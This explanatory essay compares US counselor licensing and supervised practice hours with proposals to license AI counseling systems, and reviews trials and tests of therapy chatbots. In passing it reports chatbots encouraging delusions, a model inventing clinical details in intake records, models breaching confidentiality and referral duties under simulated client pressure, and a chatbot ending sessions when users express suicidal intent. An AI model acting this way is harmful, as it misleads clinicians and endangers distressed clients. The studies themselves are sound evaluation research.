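# Supervised practice hours and probationary licenses as models for AI in counseling and care

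## How counselors are licensed, and why AI raises the question

To get a state license to practice alone, counselors in the United States must earn a graduate degree, pass an exam, and then work with clients for a long period under an experienced practitioner. The state can also revoke the license. Doctors, nurses, psychologists and social workers go through a similar process. Some physicians and legal scholars now propose one for AI systems, because those systems have begun to fill care roles. In a care role, someone advises, supports or treats a person over time, as in counseling, psychotherapy or routine medical care. Whether the comparison holds depends on what each stage of licensing does for people.

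### One counselor in Texas

To become a counselor in Texas, a person first needs a master's or doctoral degree in counseling or a related field, according to the state's rules and statutes (Texas Behavioral Health Executive Council, 2026). Anyone who began the degree since August 2017 needs at least 60 semester hours of courses in subjects such as human development, abnormal behavior, assessment, counseling methods, addictions and ethics. The degree shows that the student has studied the subject and that a university found the work good enough.

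Coursework cannot show how a student behaves with clients, so the degree must include a practicum of at least 300 hours, with at least 100 of them spent counseling clients. A hundred hours is two and a half weeks of full-time work, which is enough for a teacher to notice a student who lectures or freezes, but hardly enough to see a course of treatment go wrong after several months.

Universities also differ in how strictly they grade, so the state wants a measure that is the same for everyone. Applicants choose between two national exams. The National Counselor Examination, from the National Board for Certified Counselors (NBCC), has 200 multiple-choice items, according to NBCC's *About the National Counselor Examination (NCE)*, and only 160 of them count toward the score. *National Counselor Examination*, a description by the NBCC affiliate CCE, lists a small domain called "core counseling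 attributes", which covers genuineness, empathetic responding and positive regard. Candidates demonstrate these through written items too, and a person who can pick the empathetic reply out of a list may still fail to produce one for a client who is shouting. The alternative exam is closer to practice because it uses clinical case studies, according to CCE's *NCMHCE National Clinical Mental Health Counseling Examination*, but the cases are simulated. Texas also requires a jurisprudence exam on its own law.

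A graduate who has finished the degree and passed the exams still may not practice independently. The next step is an LPC (licensed professional counselor) Associate license. This is a probationary license, meaning a time-limited license to practice only under supervision before full licensure. States call it "associate" or "provisional," among other names, although Texas law reserves "provisional" for counselors who come with a license from another state. A probationary license is different from disciplinary probation, in which a board places conditions on an existing license after misconduct or poor practice.

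The Texas Behavioral Health Executive Council's *LPC Associate* page lists the paperwork for the associate license, which includes fingerprints, a signed agreement with a supervisor, and a report from the National Practitioner Data Bank, the federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions against clinicians. These requirements establish who the applicant is, whether they have a record, and who else will answer for their work, but they are not evidence of skill. Associate and supervisor are both fully responsible for the associate's counseling, and the state can discipline the supervisor over violations that the supervisor knew about or should have known about. The supervisor's name must appear beside the associate's on websites, bills and intake forms, so clients also know of the arrangement. The license expires after 60 months.

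The trainee must then complete supervised practice hours, which are hours of real client work overseen by a licensed practitioner. Texas requires 3,000 hours over at least 18 months. This is the first time that someone other than a teacher follows the trainee's work with many clients over a long period and can step in. A supervisor who doubts the trainee's competence must write a plan to improve it.

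Moving to a full license requires no new test of counseling skill. The Texas Behavioral Health Executive Council's *Upgrade to Full LPC* page lists the supervisor's record of the hours, a fresh jurisprudence certificate and another data bank report as requirements. Fully licensed counselors may practice independently, and no supervisor shares responsibility for their work. In Texas, even an associate who has finished all 3,000 hours must stay under supervision until the new license arrives.

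Counselors must renew their license every two years by completing 24 hours of continuing education and retaking the jurisprudence exam. Renewal is required because a license earned in 2006 is weak evidence of what a counselor knows in 2026. Course hours are not strong evidence either, but they are more recent.

Other states arrange the steps differently. In Illinois, according to *Northwestern’s Guide to Counseling Licensure Requirements by State* (2026), supervised beginners hold the title "LPC" and take a second, clinical exam after their supervised hours instead of before them. Alaska had no associate license until August 2026. Its graduates still complete their hours as unlicensed counselors under an approved supervisor, but they will need the new license after March 2027. The arrangement of the two exams and the probationary license thus varies, but all three states require a long period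 of supervised work after the degree.

### Board, scope and standard

A licensing board is the state body that grants licenses, hears complaints and can restrict or revoke a license. Texas divides this work between two bodies. A board of examiners, made up of five counselors and four members of the public, proposes the rules for the profession. The Executive Council, which also covers psychologists, social workers and family therapists, adopts the rules and issues, suspends and revokes licenses. Texas law requires new board members to take training that covers, among other topics, how a board's rules can limit competition and so conflict with federal antitrust law. This concern is reasonable, since most board members earn their living in the profession they regulate. It would be stronger if a board of counselors had to rule on an AI system that does part of their work and charges almost nothing.

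Scope of practice is the set of tasks, clients and settings that a license covers. A Texas counselor may assess and treat mental, emotional and behavioral disorders but may not diagnose a physical illness. The law also limits each method, such as hypnotherapy, to counselors trained in it. Associates have a narrower scope and generally may not carry out child custody evaluations. A draft rule in the Texas State Board of Examiners of Professional Counselors' *Full Board Meeting Agenda* (2026) would explicitly require counselors who lack the competence to help a particular person to withdraw and refer that person elsewhere. Counselors therefore have to know the limits of their own competence, which is hard to test in a written exam.

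Much supportive conversation also falls outside the licensing law. In Texas, clergy and the staff and volunteers of nonprofit organizations may counsel people without a counselor's license if they are accountable to their own institution and do not present themselves as licensed counselors.

The standard of care is what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done in the same situation. Courts and boards judge conduct against it afterwards, whereas scope of practice is fixed in advance. The judgment is difficult because counseling happens in private, and often neither side can prove who said what. The Texas board's papers for May 2026 list 75 complaints dismissed in one quarter. The largest group, 17, concerned the standard of care, and 12 of those were dismissed for insufficient evidence. An AI system may be easier to hold to a standard than a person in this respect, since its conversations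 usually leave a complete transcript.

The United Kingdom has no statutory license for counselors, and anyone may use the title. Instead, professional bodies such as the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy keep voluntary registers. They set training requirements, expect members to stay in supervision throughout their careers, and hear complaints. A public body, the Professional Standards Authority, accredits the registers. Many employers will hire only registered counselors, but the most severe penalty these bodies can impose is expulsion, and an expelled member can still see private clients.

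### What AI systems now do in care roles

AI tools for counseling differ mainly in how much stands between the system and the client. *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling* (Steigerwald, Burghardt et al., 2026) describes tools that assist the counselor and never communicate with the client directly. One of them, CAIA, condenses long email exchanges into case summaries and suggests methods. Another, HAILEY, proposes small changes to a reply while the helper is writing it. In a randomized trial with 300 volunteer supporters on the peer-support platform TalkLife, it raised the empathy of their conversations by 19.6%. With these tools, the client hears only from a human, who remains responsible for what is sent. How well this protects the client depends on how carefully the human checks the tool's output, and reviewers tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, a habit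 known as automation bias.

Other systems handle the first contact with a client and then pass the case to a human clinician. Limbic Access takes self-referrals for Britain's National Health Service and sends clinicians a structured report on risk. Dr CareSam, built on the language model GPT-4, talks with users in English or Korean and routes complex queries to human counselors. This handoff is called escalation, and these products depend on it working.

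Other systems, such as Woebot, Wysa and Youper, draw on cognitive behavioral therapy and hold the whole conversation alone, with no clinician watching in real time. Steigerwald and colleagues see the highest stakes in any bot that talks to clients directly, whether or not it refers them onward, partly because the bot is responsible for the client's safety at that moment. Tess, a chatbot that works by text message, ends the session when a user expresses suicidal intent. This has some logic as a way to keep software within its competence, but a human counselor who ended a session at that point would have to explain the decision to a licensing board.

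Surveys of the public mostly cover AI or chatbots in general, including assistants not built for counseling. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reported in November that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. These figures cover only people who use AI. Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support*, a September 2025 poll of all American adults, including those who don't use AI, found that 22% had ever used AI this way and 11% had done so in the past month.

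The best American figures for young people come from the research institute RAND, which found that 19.2% of 12- to 21-year-olds, or about 8.2 million people, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, according to KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). Earlier in 2025 the figure was around 13%, according to AAPP's *Around 1 In 5 Young People Use AI Chatbots*. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) describes research in which nearly 3% of English adolescents reported such use, with higher rates among vulnerable and marginalized groups. Part of this sixfold gap between two rich countries is probably due to how the researchers asked the question, so neither figure is strong evidence on its own.

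Most of the young Americans said that the advice helped, but nearly two-thirds had never told anyone about it. The second finding may matter more for licensing, because a supervisor cannot correct a conversation, and a board cannot investigate it, if nobody else knows about it. Professionals are more skeptical than the users. The Washington Times (2026) reported that C. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told a panel there is "absolutely no consensus in the field" that chatbots can replace therapy. The public also leans toward skepticism. In a June 2026 survey for Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 36% of adults thought that chatbots do more to hurt people with depression, 17% thought that they do more to help, and about three in ten were unsure.

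For some users, though, the alternative to a chatbot is no help at all. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports that a quarter of American adults use AI for information on physical or mental health. Of those who had done so in the past month, 14% said they could not pay for a doctor's visit. Some US states have banned AI therapy. The other responses try to allow it under conditions, and American law offers two models for that.

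### Reviewing a product or licensing a practitioner

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) currently reviews clinical AI as a product, under a category called software as a medical device. The maker states what the software is for, submits evidence that it does that safely and effectively, and may then sell it for that use. The agency has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025, *Software as a Medical Practitioner*).

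The review works because the software's task is narrow. Software that flags suspicious lesions on lung scans, for example, always takes a scan as input and produces a label, and a biopsy can show whether the label was right. If the maker tests it on 1,000 scans, 100 of which show cancer, and it flags 95 of those 100, its sensitivity is 95%. If it correctly leaves 810 of the other 900 unflagged, its specificity is 90%. These two numbers cover most of what a regulator needs to know, and they hold as long as the software and the patients stay the same.

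No test set covers every conversation a client might have with an AI counseling system. The client may type anything, and several quite different replies may be good. A reply that is harmless on the first evening may do damage in the sixth week, after the client has come to rely on the system. The same system can also discuss a divorce and, an hour later, give an opinion on an antidepressant dose.

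Updates are a separate problem. The FDA's evidence covers only the version the maker tested, but developers retrain language models, rewrite their standing instructions and replace them outright, sometimes several times a year. Since 2022 the agency has been able to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. That helps a maker who can list the changes in advance and name a test for each, which is hard when a new model may behave differently in ways its developer discovers only after release. It may also be unclear who the maker is. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes products in which one company builds the underlying model, another adapts it and third parties add plug-ins, with no clear line of accountability.

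A more basic gap arises because federal law defines a medical device by its intended use. A company that sells a chatbot to treat depression is selling a device, but a company that sells a general assistant generally is not, even if people use it for help with depression. Much of the use that the surveys count could fall outside this definition.

Licensing boards regulate the open-ended work of counseling by checking a counselor's training, requiring a supervisor to follow their work for a year or two, and setting outer limits. Within those limits, boards rely on the counselor's judgment rather than a list of permitted statements, and on complaints and lawsuits when that judgment fails. This approach appeals to Bressman and colleagues, who propose licensing clinical AI much as states license clinicians, while the FDA would still assess each system before it reaches the market.

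However, this method relies on limited evidence at the outset and assumes that a trainee who did well with the last fifty clients will do about as well with the next fifty. That assumption is usually safe for human counselors, who change slowly between earning a license and renewing it. But an AI company can replace the model behind a familiar name overnight. Frequent updates therefore complicate licensing as well as product approval, and a licensing scheme for AI would need a rule for when a changed system counts as a new applicant.

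## What exams and trials show about AI counselors, and what they miss

A state that wanted to license an AI counselor could begin with the exam that human applicants take, which AI systems can already pass. *PsychCounsel-Bench* (2025) tested a range of language models on questions based on the National Counselor Examination, one of the two exams that Texas accepts. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini both scored above the level needed for a license. OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models, so a current flagship should pass easily.

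### Why a pass means more for a person

When an applicant passes the exam, a licensing board learns that they know, for example, when a counselor must break confidentiality. The board cares more about skills with clients, such as noticing when one has gone quiet. It infers these skills from the exam result, which is reasonable for people because the knowledge and the skills usually come together. A student who learned the confidentiality rules also sat through a practicum and had a teacher point out mistakes. Before training, the student had also spent twenty or so years around upset friends and relatives. Exams don't need to test for that experience because almost everyone has it.

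A language model learns from an enormous body of text, which can make it excellent at exams without making it equally good at the other skills a counselor needs. It may have those skills anyway, but its exam score is not much evidence of them, because the link between exam scores and those skills comes from how people learn.

There is some direct evidence that an AI model's success on hard tasks doesn't guarantee success on easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 18 language models, including the current GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on short everyday tasks. Across 19 kinds of task, those that people found harder tended to be easier for the models (a correlation of −0.64, where −1 would be a perfect reversal). The models almost always got logical deduction right, though people did worst at it, and they did badly at counting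 objects in a picture, which people found easy. The comparison included only questions that at least one model had failed, which may exaggerate the contrast. Still, an examiner who assumes that anyone able to do the hard part can do the easy part would be wrong about these systems.

Counseling exams depend on the assumption that knowing the theory of counseling reflects an ability to practice it. *Psychological Counseling Ability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses exam-style questions but acknowledges that this is not necessarily true.

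### From exam questions to conversations

GPT-4o, which passed the counseling questions, did less well on questions that sounded like those of real patients. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study in which 16 physicians graded four AI systems' answers to 222 medical questions. The physicians judged 13.5% of GPT-4o's answers unsafe, compared with 5% of Claude's. The questions were about medicine rather than counseling, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but the result shows that a model can pass an exam and still give unsafe answers.

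Other researchers had clinicians judge whole sessions. In an experiment reported by Psychiatric News (2025), a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each held a 45-minute text session with the same role-playing patient. Seventy-five mental health professionals then read the transcripts without knowing AI was involved, and 43% rated the psychiatrist as very skillful, while 16% gave ChatGPT a similar rating. With only one psychiatrist and one patient, the gap may reflect that psychiatrist's skill as much as that of human therapists in general, and OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 long ago. AI did better in a more recent study. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a language model performed similarly to human practitioners in earlier research, although it struggled to apply specific techniques consistently.

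The most detailed study of ethics is *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025). Over 18 months, seven trained peer counselors played the client in 110 sessions with AI counselors, revising the systems' instructions along the way. Three licensed psychologists separately reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The models ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and two versions of Claude 3, all since superseded. The team identified 15 kinds of ethical violation, including poor handling of suicidal feelings and replies that reinforced a client's negative beliefs. The violations persisted across models and despite the revised instructions. Some of the failures looked like exam knowledge applied without judgment. In several sessions the AI counselor repeatedly labeled quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a textbook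 term from cognitive behavioral therapy, and one psychologist complained of "generic and rote definitions pulled from self-help books".

This was a qualitative study, so it gives no rate of violations. For the 27 simulated sessions, the researchers took real conversations between clients and human counselors, cut them off after a client's message, and had the model write the next reply. The client's later messages responded to the human counselor, so the psychologists could not see where the model's own replies would have led.

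*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025) reports that therapy bots then on the market encouraged delusions and failed to recognize emergencies. Invented facts can be harder to notice. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), psychiatrists played patients in first appointments with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that already has a successor. The model made up clinical details in 5 of 60 appointments. This category of error includes recording that a patient denied a symptom nobody had discussed. If that symptom were suicidal thinking, the next clinician might not ask about it. A version with extra training on simulated patients made up details in 1 of 60 appointments, but with numbers this small the improvement could easily be chance.

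### Conversations under pressure

In *When Support Crosses the Line*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond when a client keeps pushing. They assembled 1,058 scenarios in Chinese, each built around a professional duty such as confidentiality or referral. Another AI model played the client. Before each message, it tried out different kinds of pressure, such as claiming urgency or calling the chatbot the only one it could trust, and favored those most likely to produce a breach. The conversation ended at the first breach or after 15 replies.

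| Model | Breach in the first reply | Breach within 15 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.0% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.5% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.6% | 71.6% |
| ChatCounselor | 66.7% | 94.1% |

GPT-5.5, the newest of the nine models in the study, did best, although OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. ChatCounselor did worst despite being a specialized mental health model, so a product's label is a poor guide to how it will perform.

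Wang and colleagues conclude that models that start well can slip as a conversation goes on, but the figures are better evidence that small risks add up over many replies. If GPT-5.5 had kept breaching at its opening rate of 7.5% per reply, about 69% of the conversations would have contained a breach by the fifteenth reply. The actual share was 31%, which implies a rate closer to 2% for each later reply. The rate fell partly because the riskiest scenarios had already ended. A test of first replies alone would have missed three-quarters of the conversations that contained a breach.

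These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, since few clients search systematically for a counselor's weak points. The same AI model also played both the client and the judge. But distressed people do plead, get angry and ask for exceptions, and a counselor has to cope with that.

### Answering once and answering every time

Exams usually give credit for each question answered correctly once. Kelly and colleagues instead arranged their 544 questions in groups of four close variants, for instance with the names changed, and estimated how often a model would answer every variant correctly on all four tries, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

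The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. On that stricter measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92% and Claude Fable 5.2, which was not among the top five, scored 74%. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, and both would have passed an exam with a 90% pass mark, but Opus was 29 points behind on the stricter measure.

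When one of the top 12 models made an error in a group of four variants, it usually got only one variant wrong, so an exam that asks one question per topic would often miss the error. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of accounting for the detail that had changed. An AI counselor that made the same mistake might treat an unusual client as a textbook case, a problem similar to the one psychologists in the Brown University study complained about.

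The 86% is hard to apply directly to counseling because almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters little in a text conversation. On text-only groups, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97%. The puzzles also had definite answers, unlike most of what clients bring up. The study doesn't show that people are more consistent than the models, either. The human volunteers got 91% of the original questions right on one try, which is worse than the best models, and the study didn't test their consistency by asking them the same question 16 times.

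The arithmetic still matters for a care role because a long relationship contains so many replies. Suppose an AI counselor gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 messages, at random. Its score on any exam of ordinary length would look perfect, but about 63% of clients who receive 1,000 messages from it over several months would get at least one harmful reply. How much this matters depends on how serious the harm is and whether someone notices it.

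### Trials with real clients

In a randomized trial, researchers assign volunteers by chance to a chatbot or a control group, then compare the groups' symptoms instead of grading the chatbot's replies. The best-known trial of a generative AI therapist tested Therabot, a language model that a Dartmouth College team fine-tuned on mental health dialogues selected by experts. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau report that the team recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The team gave 106 of them access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waitlist.

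The Therabot users got daily prompts for four weeks, then could start conversations without reminders for another four. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in people with depression and 31% in those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in the eating disorder group. Participants reported that they trusted Therabot, and felt they were working together with it, about as much as patients report with human therapists.

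The percentages compare users' symptoms with their own symptoms at the start of the trial. Depression often lifts without treatment, and people tend to join trials when they feel especially bad, so some of the 51% improvement would probably have happened anyway. The control group allows for this, and Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) confirms that Therabot beat the waitlist. But people on a waitlist know they are getting nothing yet, so the trial cannot separate the effect of Therabot's therapy from that of daily attention from any friendly app. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, compared the results to those of outpatient therapy, but no participant was assigned to a human therapist.

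The researchers also monitored the conversations to check whether Therabot's replies followed good practice, and stood ready to step in if a user expressed suicidal thoughts or the software misbehaved. They seldom had to, but the trial is still evidence about a chatbot supervised by clinicians. In tests of earlier versions, more than 90% of replies were consistent with good practice, so up to a tenth may not have been. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said in March 2025 that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". The version of Therabot in the trial is older than any of today's leading models.

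*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) followed 147 adults, none of them in psychiatric treatment, for three weeks and relied on software to keep them safe. One group used ChatMind, an AI therapy app that referred users to national helplines if it detected talk of self-harm. A second group used ordinary ChatGPT, then mostly running GPT-4o, with only its built-in safeguards. A third group received no intervention.

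On one of two depression scales, both chatbot groups improved more than the third group, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither chatbot showed a clear benefit on the other depression scale, on anxiety or on well-being. ChatMind, the therapy app, did not beat ChatGPT on any measure, though the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference. Only 39% of the ChatMind group finished all their sessions. The researchers reported no safety incidents, but the trial lasted three weeks and its volunteers were not in psychiatric care, so it was not a demanding test of an automated safeguard.

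A 12-week trial with distressed university students compared an AI platform with face-to-face group therapy, which is a more demanding comparison than a waitlist but not the same as individual counseling. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports that students who used the platform ended with lower anxiety than those in group therapy. According to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI may help reduce anxiety in young adults*, the investigators thought the technology was best suited to early help or to use alongside other care.

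In the longest trial, access to a generative AI chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a full year (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). Offering access is a weaker treatment than getting people to use a chatbot every day, as the Therabot team did, but it is closer to what happens when a company releases an app.

Together, the trials suggest a small benefit for depression. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 20 randomized trials in which chatbots lowered depression scores by 0.21 standard deviations. At that size, the average chatbot user would end up less depressed than about 58% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if chatbots had no effect. Under a more cautious calculation, the depression result was also consistent with no effect, and the effect on anxiety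 was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated 14 of the 20 trials at high risk of bias.

### What a few weeks cannot show

Most of these trials are short. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* lists 18 trials from one earlier review, and 15 of them lasted eight weeks or less. Some harms that worry clinicians take longer to develop. A client may gradually stop seeing friends, or feel better in week four and relapse in month six. A counselor who avoids every difficult subject might also get good results on a four-week questionnaire.

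Rare harms are an even bigger problem. If a chatbot caused a serious crisis in one user out of 1,000, there would be a 90% chance that nobody in a trial of 106 users, like Therabot's, had such a crisis. Even if none of the 106 came to serious harm, the true rate could be almost 3%. Among the roughly 8 million young Americans who have asked a chatbot for mental health advice, one in 1,000 would be about 8,000 people. A trial would need several thousand users to detect harm at that rate. The review of 20 trials also found that safety reporting was minimal.

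Updates also complicate trials, since a new version may need retesting. If staff are ready to intervene during a trial, its results may not hold once they leave. Reviewing live cases could catch problems that a trial is too small or too short to find, but only if the review continues long enough. In the Therabot trial, users spent about six hours each with the chatbot, about 640 hours in total, and no one's treatment lasted more than eight weeks. By comparison, an associate counselor in Texas needs 3,000 supervised hours over at least 18 months.

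## Supervised practice hours for human counselors, and whether they work

Many states require 3,000 supervised hours, as Texas does, but the amount of counseling in those hours can vary widely. Trainees spend some of the hours with clients and the rest on indirect work such as case notes and administration. A chart that the University of Vermont (2025) compiled for its counseling students shows the split for several places, although licensing boards can change their requirements.

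| | Total hours | Hours with clients | Hours with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 3,000 | 2,250 | not listed |
| Alaska | 3,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Arizona | 3,200 | 1,600 | 100 |
| Arkansas | 3,000 | 1,500 | 100 |
| Colorado | 2,000 | not listed | 100 |
| District of Columbia | 3,500 | not listed | 200 |
| Florida | 2,000 | 1,500 | 100 |

Florida requires 1,000 fewer total hours than Alaska but 500 more with clients, so its trainees get more practice at counseling. Supervision time varies less. Most of these states spread the hours over at least two years, so 100 hours of supervision comes to about an hour a week. Florida trainees must meet their supervisor at least every two weeks, and Delaware trainees can do up to half of their supervision by video.

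The rules on who may supervise mostly concern credentials. Alaska requires a board-approved licensed professional counselor. Connecticut also accepts family therapists, social workers, psychologists and psychiatrists. These credentials show that a supervisor is qualified to treat clients, but a good therapist may still be poor at spotting someone else's mistakes.

### What a supervisor sees

Most supervision takes place after the session, so the supervisor depends on what the trainee brings to the meeting. The quickest method is for the trainee to describe the week's clients, which can cover everyone in an hour, but trainees cannot report problems they missed. Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues note in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016) that therapists tend to overestimate their own effectiveness and overlook clients whose treatment is failing. Case notes have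 the same weakness because the trainee writes them too.

Recordings show what the trainee said and how the client responded, but an hour of recording takes an hour to watch, so supervisors usually watch only a sample. At the university counseling center that Goldberg and colleagues studied, trainees had one to three hours of supervision a week, and supervisors had to watch video of selected sessions. *Effectiveness of cognitive behavioral therapy* (Hiltunen, Kocys and Perrin-Wallqvist, 2013) describes a Swedish training center where trainees recorded their sessions and met a supervisor in groups of four every third week. At the Heidelberg Institute of Psychotherapy, an experienced therapist supervises every fourth session, according to *Examining childhood experiences and personality functioning as potential predictors*.

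Only live supervision lets the supervisor correct a mistake before the session ends. *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called "bug in the eye", in which the supervisor watches the session and types advice onto a screen that only the therapist can see. The supervisor has to spend as much time as the trainee does, which makes the method hard to use for every session.

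By Alaska's figures, a supervisor may observe little of a trainee's work. A trainee who finishes in two years, working 50 weeks a year, works 30 hours a week. Ten of those hours are with clients and 20 are for other work, including one hour with the supervisor. If each session lasts an hour, the weekly meeting allows six minutes to discuss each one, and the trainee holds 1,000 sessions over the two years. Clients at the center in Goldberg and colleagues' study came about eight times on average, excluding those who quit after one or two sessions. At that rate, the trainee would treat about 125 people.

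If the trainee only describes the sessions, the supervisor observes none of the 1,000 hours. If they spend a quarter of every meeting on recordings, the supervisor observes 25 hours, or 2.5%. A supervisor who watched one full session a week outside the meetings would see 10%.

Suppose the trainee badly mishandles one session in 50, or 20 over the two years. A supervisor who watched 25 whole sessions, picked at random, would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of them. With 100 sessions, the chance rises to 88%. In practice, sessions are seldom picked at random. Trainees may bring their worst hour of the week if they want help, or their best if they are afraid of failing.

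Written counseling doesn't need to be recorded for a supervisor, but reviewing it still takes time. Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues (2026), in *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention*, studied a German program for depression in which therapists sent clients written feedback through an online platform. A supervisor checked each therapist's first two messages in each part of the program. Late replies are much easier to detect than poor ones, and after those first two messages the platform alerted the supervisor if a reply was late.

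### Four purposes

A state might require supervised hours for four reasons, and each needs its own evidence. If the purpose is teaching, trainees should do better with later clients than with earlier ones. Supervision can also protect current clients, for example when a supervisor catches a suicide risk the trainee missed, even if the trainee learns nothing from it. If the purpose is screening, unfit trainees should never get a full license, whether or not supervision improves the others. Finally, the hours may form professional habits, such as asking a colleague for advice, that last after supervision ends.

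Researchers have mostly studied teaching, because they can measure it with ordinary questionnaires and ratings of sessions.

### Does supervision improve therapy?

Schreyer and colleagues searched six databases up to June 2025 and found 32 studies that measured results before and after supervision. They could combine 13 of these in a meta-analysis, which averages results across studies. The table shows effects in standard deviations, with positive numbers favoring the supervision under study.

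| Outcome | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's competence | 0.47 | −0.14 to 1.07 | 7 |
| Working relationship with the client | 0.52 | −0.24 to 1.27 | 8 |
| Reduction in the client's symptoms | 0.24 | 0.00 to 0.48 | 9 |

None of the three averages is statistically significant, but many of the trials compared two kinds of supervision, such as live advice and later video review, which would hide any benefit that both kinds share. When trials compared supervision with no supervision, the effects on competence (0.95) and the working relationship (1.12) were large and significant, though these figures come from only three and four comparisons, respectively. The effects were close to zero when trials compared two kinds of supervision. Having a supervisor may therefore matter more than which technique the supervisor uses.

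The evidence that supervision benefits clients is weaker. The average effect of 0.24 is about as large as that of chatbots on depression in the review of 20 trials, and just as uncertain. Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for all three outcomes. Only three of the 16 randomized trials had a low risk of bias. The therapists also averaged only about nine supervision sessions, or roughly 11 hours, so these studies can't show what 100 hours would do.

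Individual trials have had mixed results. *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care* (Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor, 2017) includes a trial in which clients with depression improved more if their therapist had a supervisor. The advantage was 0.50 standard deviations when supervision focused on skills and 0.76 when it focused on what was happening between therapist and client. But a trial with 385 clients found that special supervision in motivational interviewing, a method for helping people change their behavior, did not increase abstinence from drugs or alcohol compared with usual supervision.

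More observation did not always help, either. In another trial in the meta-analysis, supervision that included listening to session recordings was barely better than no supervision. The investigators suggested that the listening had left less time to discuss cases, which is a tradeoff when supervision is limited to one hour a week.

A newer and much longer study by Saadet Zumbul and Dennis Kivlighan (2026) followed 45 doctoral trainees and 192 clients at an American university, according to Daryl Chow, a psychologist who trains supervisors. The trainees had an hour of individual supervision every week and two hours of group supervision every other week, and they reviewed recordings with their supervisors. As trainees accumulated hours with clients, those clients' distress fell, with a small-to-moderate effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But later clients did not benefit more from the trainee's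 experience than earlier ones.

Chow concludes that the close supervision helped with particular cases without making the trainees better in general. If so, it did more to protect current clients than to teach trainees. A simpler explanation for part of the effect may be that clients improved as their own therapy went on. They came for about 60 sessions on average, and each session also added to the trainee's hours. The study had no unsupervised trainees for comparison, so it could not distinguish between these explanations.

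### Does experience improve therapy?

Requiring many hours of supervised practice makes the most sense if therapists get better with experience. Goldberg and colleagues tested this with 18 years of records from a large university counseling center, covering 170 therapists and 6,591 clients. Before each session, clients filled in a 45-item questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life. The researchers compared each client's first and last scores, then checked whether a therapist's later clients improved more than the earlier ones.

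On average, clients improved slightly less as their therapists gained experience. The typical client improved by 0.94 standard deviations, which is comparable to results in clinical trials, but this figure fell by 0.012 for each year of the therapist's experience, which would come to 0.12 over ten years. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that each additional year meant about one fewer successful outcome for every 148 clients. The decline remained after they adjusted for clients' initial distress, the length of treatment and the therapist's caseload.

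Results improved over time for 67 of the 170 therapists (39%), but half of the therapists had 19 clients or fewer in the data, so chance could explain many of these improvements. One small benefit of experience was that clients of more experienced therapists were less likely to leave after one or two sessions.

The study is better evidence of how therapists change over a career than of how they change in their first months of practice. On average, therapists had started graduate school five years before their first client in the records, and they may have made their biggest gains by then. Goldberg and colleagues also describe a study that followed 23 trainees through their training. The trainees formed better relationships with clients and got better at helping techniques, but their clients' symptoms did not improve any more than before.

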